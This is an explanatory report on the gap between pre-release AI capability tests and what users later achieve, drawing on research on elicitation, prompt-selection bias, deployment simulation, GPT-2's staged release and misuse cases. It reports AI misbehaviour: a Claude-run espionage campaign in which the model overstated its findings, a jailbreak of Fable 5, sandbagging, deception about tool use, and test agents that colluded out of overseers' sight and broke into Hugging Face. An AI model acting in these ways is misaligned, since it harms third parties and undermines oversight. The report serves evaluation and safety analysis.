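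The setting that still mattered was whether the model reasoned at all. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, while giving models eight times as much room to reason added between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Prompting models to try harder doesn't do much either. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models given a prompt that demanded maximum effort wrote 10–15% more reasoning, with the same or slightly better accuracy. The paper also found that unrelated text around a question makes models reason less, and that the prompt could not undo this. A model's score can therefore still depend on the text around the question, even when clever wording no longer helps.

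These results are good evidence that the known prompting tricks can add little more, at least on multiple-choice questions and for the four fairly small open-weight set-ups that Preet and colleagues tested with reasoning on. They are much weaker evidence that nobody will find a new trick. Known methods had also stopped producing gains just before step-by-step prompting was introduced. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, the 2022 model scored 33.7% on MultiArith with two ordinary examples and 33.8% with eight, and Wei and colleagues saw no significant gain from going up to 16. Writing out the working in the same eight examples raised the 2022 model's score to about 92%.

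If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that a model already gained in pre-training, outsiders may be able to reach those abilities in other ways. *NeuReasoner* (2026) offers some support for this. Without further training, it guides a base model through each step of a problem using structured prompts based on theories of human thinking. The guided base models matched or beat versions with a trained thinking mode on several kinds of task, but fell short on risk-taking and on decisions under uncertainty. A developer that publishes a base model may therefore be publishing much of the reasoning ability that it meant to add later.

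Reinforcement learning no longer always takes little compute, however. By one account, xAI used about as much compute on it for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Developers shouldn't have to worry about ordinary users bringing out an ability that needs that much training, because few of them could afford it.

People disagree most about tasks whose results are hard to check, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answer. Companies have put enormous effort into one area where a program often can, which is coding. On a standard test of fixing software bugs, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with only a command line and 74% with fuller software around it, so the extra scaffolding added only 7 points. Anthropic also had a Claude model run a small shop, where it made a series of poor business decisions. The company attributed many of them to missing tools and prompts that needed more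 care, and expected better scaffolding to fix much of the problem. That's plausible, but a company that sells the model has a reason to blame the scaffold. People who have watched models fail on unfamiliar code often think the models just aren't clever enough.

A released model may also gain from more computing power at the time of use. One guess is that spending as much on a task as a human worker would cost could bring results 6 to 12 months early, though this would be too expensive for most purposes. Land's system takes roughly this approach. Its gain came from making many different attempts and choosing well among them. He found that detailed prompt templates and repeated revision made the attempts more alike and lowered the score, which fits the finding that elaborate prompts no longer help.

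Researchers could measure the remaining gap directly by taking the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago, applying every technique found since, and seeing how close they come to today's models. If the old models caught up, the tests at their release would have missed a great deal, but if they stayed well behind, most of the progress would have come from new training. Anyone with the hardware can run this experiment on open-weight models, while hosted models can be tested only if the developer keeps the old versions available.

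## Why might tests before release understate what users later achieve?

Asking GPT-3 to think step by step would have worked when OpenAI first gave users access to it, but OpenAI had not tested the model that way. A developer can test only the methods it has thought of and has time to try, so its results tend to fall below what people eventually achieve.

A model has a capability if any feasible method gets it to succeed, so the relevant measure is the highest success rate over all feasible methods. Testers try only some of these methods, so the highest rate they find can't exceed the highest possible rate and may fall below it. Suppose three prompts succeed 10%, 25% and 40% of the time, and a fourth, which the testers don't try, succeeds 70% of the time. Their best result will be 40%. Trying the fourth prompt would raise it to 70%, while running the first three more often would only measure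 their success rates more precisely.

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that safety measures must at least guard against the capabilities a test has found, but nobody can say how much further they need to go. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then built Project Naptime, a scaffold for security work, and with it the same model exploited 71% in one attempt each and all of them in several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may learn the missing skills from examples in a prompt.

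*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which tests estimate a lower bound on an AI system's dangerous abilities. It recommends dividing effort between tests close to the best performance seen so far and tests of more severe abilities, because the latter limit how far the estimate can fall behind the system's actual abilities. In the model, competition between developers can keep them from building up enough testing resources or from acting on a good estimate.

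### What users have that testers lack

Users have more time than developers to find out what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that developers can't run capability tests constantly. A company that delays a release to test for longer also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, while users can keep trying new things with a released model for years.

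There are also far more users than testers. If a company has 50 people test a model full time for four weeks, they will spend about 8,000 hours on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If one in a thousand of them spent an hour trying something unusual, they would spend 700,000 hours in total, nearly 90 times as much as the testers. Much of that effort would be duplicated, but it would come from people with many kinds of expertise who want the model to do something for them. By contrast, red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

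Testers often can't attempt the real task. DeepMind's researchers give the example of biological weapons. Testers can't watch an amateur try to build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Such a test may be narrower than the real task, and someone attempting the real task may find an approach the test didn't allow for.

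Tools built after a test can make its result out of date, as Naptime did. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that a system is safe, accepts that GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For stronger models, it says developers need a large safety margin, because they can't easily rule out that a better scaffold will make a model dangerous after release.

Users of an old model can also pair it with a newer one, which might write its prompts, check its answers or produce examples for fine-tuning it. Testers can't do this before the newer model exists. But if the newer model does most of the task, the result is mainly evidence about the newer model.

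Sometimes testers don't have the final version. Developers usually alternate between further training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so early tests may be run on a version that the public never uses.

Barnett and Thiergart note that to judge the risk of misuse, testers only need to be better at finding dangerous abilities than the people who might misuse the model, not to find everything it can do. A developer can give testers an advantage over users by providing a version without safety training, or by letting them fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks, and keeping both from the public. In principle, if these testers failed to find a dangerous ability, that would be good evidence that outsiders will fail too.

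Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall well short of finding everything users could do with a model. Any advantage testers have over users disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but not necessarily a government with its own specialists, whose abilities are secret. Such a government may not bother with a model weaker than its own experts, unless the model can automate an attack on a scale that people can't manage.

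A model might also deliberately do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

### How picking the best prompt overstates a score

The lower-bound argument applies to true success rates, but testers have only measured scores, which partly depend on luck. The more methods they try, the more likely one is to score high by luck.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes a problem for researchers who use models to label texts. Several prompts may be equally good but will get slightly different scores on any finite set of texts. The prompt with the highest score was probably lucky on those texts, so its score is likely too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even though choosing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

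Suppose every prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of *n* questions, the standard error of a prompt's score, which is the typical size of its error, is √(0.25/*n*). This is 12.5 percentage points for 16 questions and about 3 points for 256. On average, the best of four prompts scores about 1.03 standard errors above its true accuracy, and the best of 16 scores about 1.77 above. With 16 prompts and 16 questions, the best prompt's expected score is 50 + 1.77 × 12.5, or about 72%.

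| Prompts tried, all with a true accuracy of 50% | Best score on 16 questions | On 64 questions | On 256 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 56% | 53% |
| 16 | 72% | 61% | 56% |

The table assumes that chance affects each prompt's score independently. In practice, the model answers the same questions with every prompt and tends to get the same ones right, which reduces the overstatement.

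Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that improve their own instructions. In each of up to 20 rounds, small versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, wrote four new variants of an instruction. The system scored all four on a small set of questions, which stayed the same across rounds, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used to choose the instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and solving maths word problems.

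When the system used 16 questions to choose an instruction, the final one scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some of the improvement was real, since the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace, and the system sometimes kept a worse one because it had scored well by chance. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but the final results were no better than those from keeping the highest scorer. They found the same overstatement in two existing programs for improving prompts, where it reached 26 and 7 points with 16 questions.

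The remedy is a held-out set, a group of questions that testers don't use for choosing a prompt. They choose the prompt on other questions and report its score on the held-out set. Luck on the first questions doesn't carry over, so the reported score is right on average. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out questions removed the average error in a reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Within that margin, a score obtained this way can again serve as a lower bound. Testers have to avoid reusing the held-out questions to choose another prompt, because those questions then become part of the selection.

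### Other ways a test can score too high

A model may have memorised the answers to test questions that appeared in its training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers don't track or disclose such overlap. A held-out set doesn't solve this, because the model may have seen those questions too. New questions help, as do private ones, such as the puzzles that the ARC Prize organisers keep off the web. On multiple-choice tests, a model can also find shortcuts to the right option without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

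Tests before release can also overstate what an ordinary customer will get. A company can report a score from a setting that uses more computing power per question than the one it sells, or test a version without safety training, which will answer requests that the public version refuses. These may still be the right results for a release decision, because a determined user might get around the safeguards or pay for more computation.

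Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They report errors in both directions. As an example of tests overstating usefulness, they cite an AI agent that wrote working code, but its documentation and formatting needed considerable effort from people before the code could be used in a real project. In another study, experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks with AI help, although they believed it had made them faster. This evidence is from before December 2025, and newer models may do better.

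Tests can also miss harm. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

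A test can both overstate what most people get from a model and understate what the most skilled user can get. A typical office worker may do worse than the benchmark suggests, while someone who spends a month building a scaffold may do much better. Evidence that AI disappoints in everyday work therefore doesn't show that the test found everything the model could do.

### Old models in published research

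Independent researchers could correct a developer's results by testing models after release. To see how well published studies do this, Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) searched an academic database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Out of 112,303 candidates, they identified 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model to extract details from each paper and checked samples of its output.

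One study compared the strongest model in each paper it reviewed with the best one publicly available when the tests took place. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. Across the whole sample, it grew by about 4 points a year.

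The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could read gave a date. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score had a median gap of 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The gap was positive under every assumption they tried.

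This gap differs from the elicitation gap because the audit compares old models with newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They expected papers with negative findings to use models further behind the best available, but found no reliable difference.

They also found that, among full-text papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on. Among those on models that can use tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Someone who reads that AI cannot do a task often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get it to succeed.

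Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much settings might matter with a nine-step drop in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The scores start at 80.8% and end at an estimated 9.9% for a weak model with poor settings. Six of the steps are estimates, and the three based on measured results also involve a change of model, so the example doesn't show how much of the drop comes from elicitation.

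### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Unlike outside researchers, developers have records of how people use their models. In July 2026, OpenAI published a way to use these records to predict a new model's behaviour, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

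The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

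For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results. The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but on average it was no better. It did worst on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it has run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed one of the likely causes. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

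Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their method would have caught it before that release, although this is one fairly common behaviour and they tested for it afterwards. The method also makes tests look more like ordinary use. When they asked a model whether records came from tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each type of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

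Outside researchers can do a less accurate version of this exercise with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data.

These predictions are all about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A capability depends on the best result anyone can get, which can improve a lot without changing the average. If one person finds a prompt that gets a model to write working malware, the rate of misbehaviour across hundreds of millions of conversations would barely change. Tests can also easily miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have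 about a 90% chance of missing it.

Old conversations are also a poor guide to new abilities, because they contain what people thought worth asking an older model to do. Williams and colleagues warn that their method may miss risks from a model's new abilities if the old conversations don't give it a reason to use them. Their main predictions also leave out API customers and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These users are the most likely to build scaffolds around a model.

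## Has anything dangerous been found in a model after its release?

People have used released models to steal data, defraud strangers and spy on dissidents. In nearly all the cases developers have made public, the model did something its developer already knew it could do, such as writing fluent text or working code. No catastrophe on public record was caused by an ability discovered only after release.

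Accounts of this record often fail to distinguish an unexpected ability from an unexpected use of a known one. For example, a developer may know that its model can write convincing advertisements but never have considered that someone could use it to advertise a fake cure. People can also do serious harm by using a model in exactly the way its developer feared.

### What OpenAI caught in GPT-3's first two years

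OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 for influence operations, in which a government or political group floods the public with misleading content, a risk it had studied since before GPT-2. It built its rules and monitoring around that risk and the risk that people would use Codex to write malicious software. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some advertised dubious medical products in bulk, and others had the model act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer.

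OpenAI guessed wrong about how people would misuse GPT-3. It capped the length of the model's replies because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then studied longer replies in a pilot with a few customers and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater danger.

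More skilful prompting before release would not have corrected either mistake. No one doubted that GPT-3 could write an advertisement, but OpenAI didn't know what people would want from it. OpenAI found that existing academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw, partly because their prompts were unlike those of real users. It learned about the misuse by watching its customers, which isn't possible for the developer of a downloaded model such as Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's figure covers only the actors it caught, and it gave no breakdown by type, so we can't tell from its account how common medical spam was compared with political propaganda.

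Later reports include both expected and unexpected uses. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) covers cases that OpenAI published in February 2026. One group of accounts used ChatGPT to run a dating scam on Indonesian men, which OpenAI thought probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Another account, linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, worked on a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI had worried about this kind of use from the start.

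### A chess player that nobody had advertised

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Grant Slatton, a programmer, soon reported on Twitter that it could play chess at a rating of about 1,800, the level of a strong club player. He gave it the written moves of a game so far and had it continue with the next one. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, then had it play many games against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1,750, although it made an illegal move in roughly 16% of the games.

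This ability was surprising but harmless. After trying the versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned for chat, Slatton had concluded that GPT models could not play chess. Their failures at chess were poor evidence about a closely related model that took its input in a different form. A dangerous skill could be discovered in the same way.

### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

The most serious such case that a developer has described in detail began in September 2025, when Anthropic noticed unusual activity in Claude Code, a product that lets its Claude models write code and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into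 a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

The attackers had built their own scaffold, which split an attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress, and carried results from one session to the next. It also connected Claude to security tools that anyone can download. Most of the jobs looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. People picked the targets and approved each escalation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and its operator reviewed the work in two to ten minutes.

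Anthropic wrote that the attackers' custom software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude could already scan a network, write code that exploits a flaw and sort through a stolen database. The software combined these skills to attack many targets at once, faster than human hackers could. Anthropic had expected such abilities to improve, but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. By the definition used here, running most of an intrusion was a capability of the released model, even though each part was familiar. Of all the public cases, this comes closest to the discovery of a dangerous capability after release.

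During the attacks, Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security specialists complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list indicators of compromise, digital traces such as web addresses and file signatures that let other organisations see whether the same attackers have targeted them. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published none, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair a marketing stunt. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of frightening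 people so that governments would regulate openly published models out of existence. Meta published such models, so LeCun also had an interest in the question.

The other complaint was that Anthropic had understated how much the humans did. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the attack as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing scripts could have saved as much labour. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the story plausible, including that the group split up tasks and broke into only a small share of its targets, but thought it was probably overstated. Both still expected such AI tools to make spying easier.

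The doubt about the percentage seems justified. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, and could not see any planning or checking that the attackers did elsewhere. But the precise share matters little for a release decision, because even if the model did only half of the work, a small team could attack far more organisations than before.

Anthropic's later evidence is somewhat easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical indicators for some of them. One operation was run by a Russian espionage group that attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described separately in July 2026. The group also had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic reported that every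 class of attacker it had investigated now worked in much the way GTG-1002 had, and that free scaffolds such as PentAGI give anyone much of the same machinery. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that skill at coordinating AI agents, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

Several of the people involved were not elite hackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a single month. In another case, a criminal group linked to ShinyHunters, known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all of the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from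 over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Banning a user doesn't always undo the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software that the state intelligence service could use to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system uses a different model and runs on the service's own computers, so the ban stopped only the development work.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

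On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

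The cause was a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that Amazon researchers found after the release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompt got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department acted over potential jailbreaks.

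Amazon's researchers had discovered a gap in the safeguards, not a new ability. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, which was why it had restricted Mythos 5. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, weaker ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If Anthropic's results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk.

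This is Anthropic's own assessment of a fault in its product, and the government published little of its reasoning. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The government might reasonably have worried about what the next jailbreak would unlock. A jailbreak matters most when the model can do something that other available models can't, and Mythos 5 showed that this model could.

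Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. That doesn't prove none exists, just as failing to find a capability doesn't prove a model lacks it. Anthropic acknowledged this and wrote that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that applying that standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

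To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much more they let a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find.

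### Models that did damage while under test

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still measuring what their models could do. In August, METR published an independent investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

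The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Both companies were testing for hacking ability, so the ability was hardly a surprise. They misjudged what the agents would do with it and whether the test environment would contain them. Withholding the models from the public would not have protected Hugging Face. A test that gives a model tools, many attempts and a route to the internet is already a way of using it, so before the test begins, the developer has to prepare for abilities it has not yet measured.

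### No catastrophe so far

Sceptics have a good argument that if unknown abilities were a major danger, hundreds of millions of users should have found a catastrophic one by now. In the six years since GPT-3 opened to users, people have found surprising abilities such as web design and chess. The harm has come mostly from spam, fraud, surveillance and hacking, which people were doing before language models existed. OpenAI had also warned that GPT-2 could be misused, then reported finding little sign of it.

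The usual reply is that earlier models were too weak to test this, since no amount of ingenuity can draw out a dangerous ability that a model doesn't have. Evidence from biology gives this some support. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. A clean record for the 2025 models is therefore very weak evidence about the current ones.

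The record is more reassuring the more past releases resemble the next one. The calculation for a run of failed attempts also works for a run of releases without a catastrophe. If there have been 50 major releases, all equally risky, the highest plausible chance of catastrophe per release is about 6%. If only the latest ten are strong enough to count, it rises to about 26%. The record therefore neither rules out nor establishes a risk that most people would consider unacceptable.

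The reply also has a weakness, because people could repeat it after every generation of models that passes without disaster. It needs a testable prediction. One is that misuse should become more serious as models improve, and hacking fits so far. The misuse OpenAI chose to highlight in 2022 was medical spam and racist role-play, whereas Anthropic's cases from 2026 include state espionage and the theft of data from thousands of organisations at once. Part of the change may come from growth in users and better detection, so the trend is only suggestive.

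The sceptic's best recent evidence is that Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models up to August 2026, apart from one operation to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Those models were among the strongest available, but they had unusually strict safeguards, and Fable 5 had been public for only about two months. The attackers Anthropic caught were using its weaker models.

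## What was staged release meant to do, and what did it show?

A developer that expects users to find abilities it missed can first publish a weaker version of the model, or give access to only a few users, and watch what happens before going further. OpenAI tried the first approach with GPT-2 in 2019 and the second with GPT-3 in 2020. It learned far more about its model's abilities from the second.

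### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, but it could write a page or more of coherent text on a subject the user chose. On well-covered subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, abuse and spam, or to impersonate others online, and added that there might be harmful uses it could not yet anticipate. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller model.

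OpenAI gave no public schedule for the rest, promising only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it published the next size up and began to call the approach staged release. MIT Technology Review noted this change of position that August. Staged release was meant to give people time to study each model, discuss its effects on society and see what its release had done before the next one came out. OpenAI also started sharing the two largest models privately with partners in AI and security.

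| Step in 2019 | Weights | What OpenAI reported at that step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse, with no evidence yet either way |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI's early posts give the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

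Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Each has about twice as many weights as the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish the largest model. It had been more worried in August, when it cited another Cornell result: 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles to imitate how a propagandist would work, which tests misuse better than using whatever the model wrote first.

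OpenAI also hoped that software could learn to spot machine-written text. Its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be. OpenAI published the detector anyway, while acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

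The most worrying finding came from extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that produced propaganda for each. By this report's definition, every GPT-2 model that OpenAI had published in a form the researchers could fine-tune had this capability. OpenAI still released the largest model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code, instructions or actual cases.

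Most of this evidence did not depend on releasing the smaller models first. Cornell scored the largest model directly, and OpenAI built its detector from the largest model's output. Only the finding of no misuse came from watching public use, and by November the public had only had access to the three smaller sizes. OpenAI would have learned nearly as much by giving the full model to its partners without releasing any model publicly.

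The public found at least one use missing from OpenAI's February list, which covered writing assistants, chatbots, translation and speech recognition. Between the May and August releases, DeepTabNine developed a tool based on GPT-2 that completes programmers' code, a year before users had GPT-3 writing web pages.

### What the critics said in 2019

Many machine-learning researchers were angry. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reports that they accused OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and held back an important advance. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt, and other researchers couldn't fully check the results. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had shown the full model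 to a few journalists before publishing the research, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse had followed.

People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* describes them as glad that someone had begun to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake text had never been easier to make and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever.

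OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. This addresses the charge of overconfidence but not the complaint about the journalists. OpenAI could point to its partnerships as evidence of openness. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that sharing the model with trusted participants eased one problem with closed research, its tendency to favour large institutions over small ones.

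Replication was the critics' strongest practical point, because withholding a model achieves little if others can build it. OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but argued that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time. By August more than five groups had reproduced it, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights. But when OpenAI took its August step, nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size, so the delay had held for at least six months. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases of their own.

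The last three months of the nine-month staged release provided little protection, however, because others had released larger language models by November. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the community a complete test case.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the critics were right. GPT-2 may have been harmless all along, as they thought, or the delay may have given misuse less chance to start. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparable model released all at once, under the same conditions, and monitored for misuse.

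### Why a small model is a poor guide to a large one

A developer that stages a release by size has to guess from the smaller models how the larger ones will behave. The guess may be good for harms that grow smoothly with size. Readers found text from each larger GPT-2 model somewhat more credible, and the third credibility score was close to what one would have predicted from the first two.

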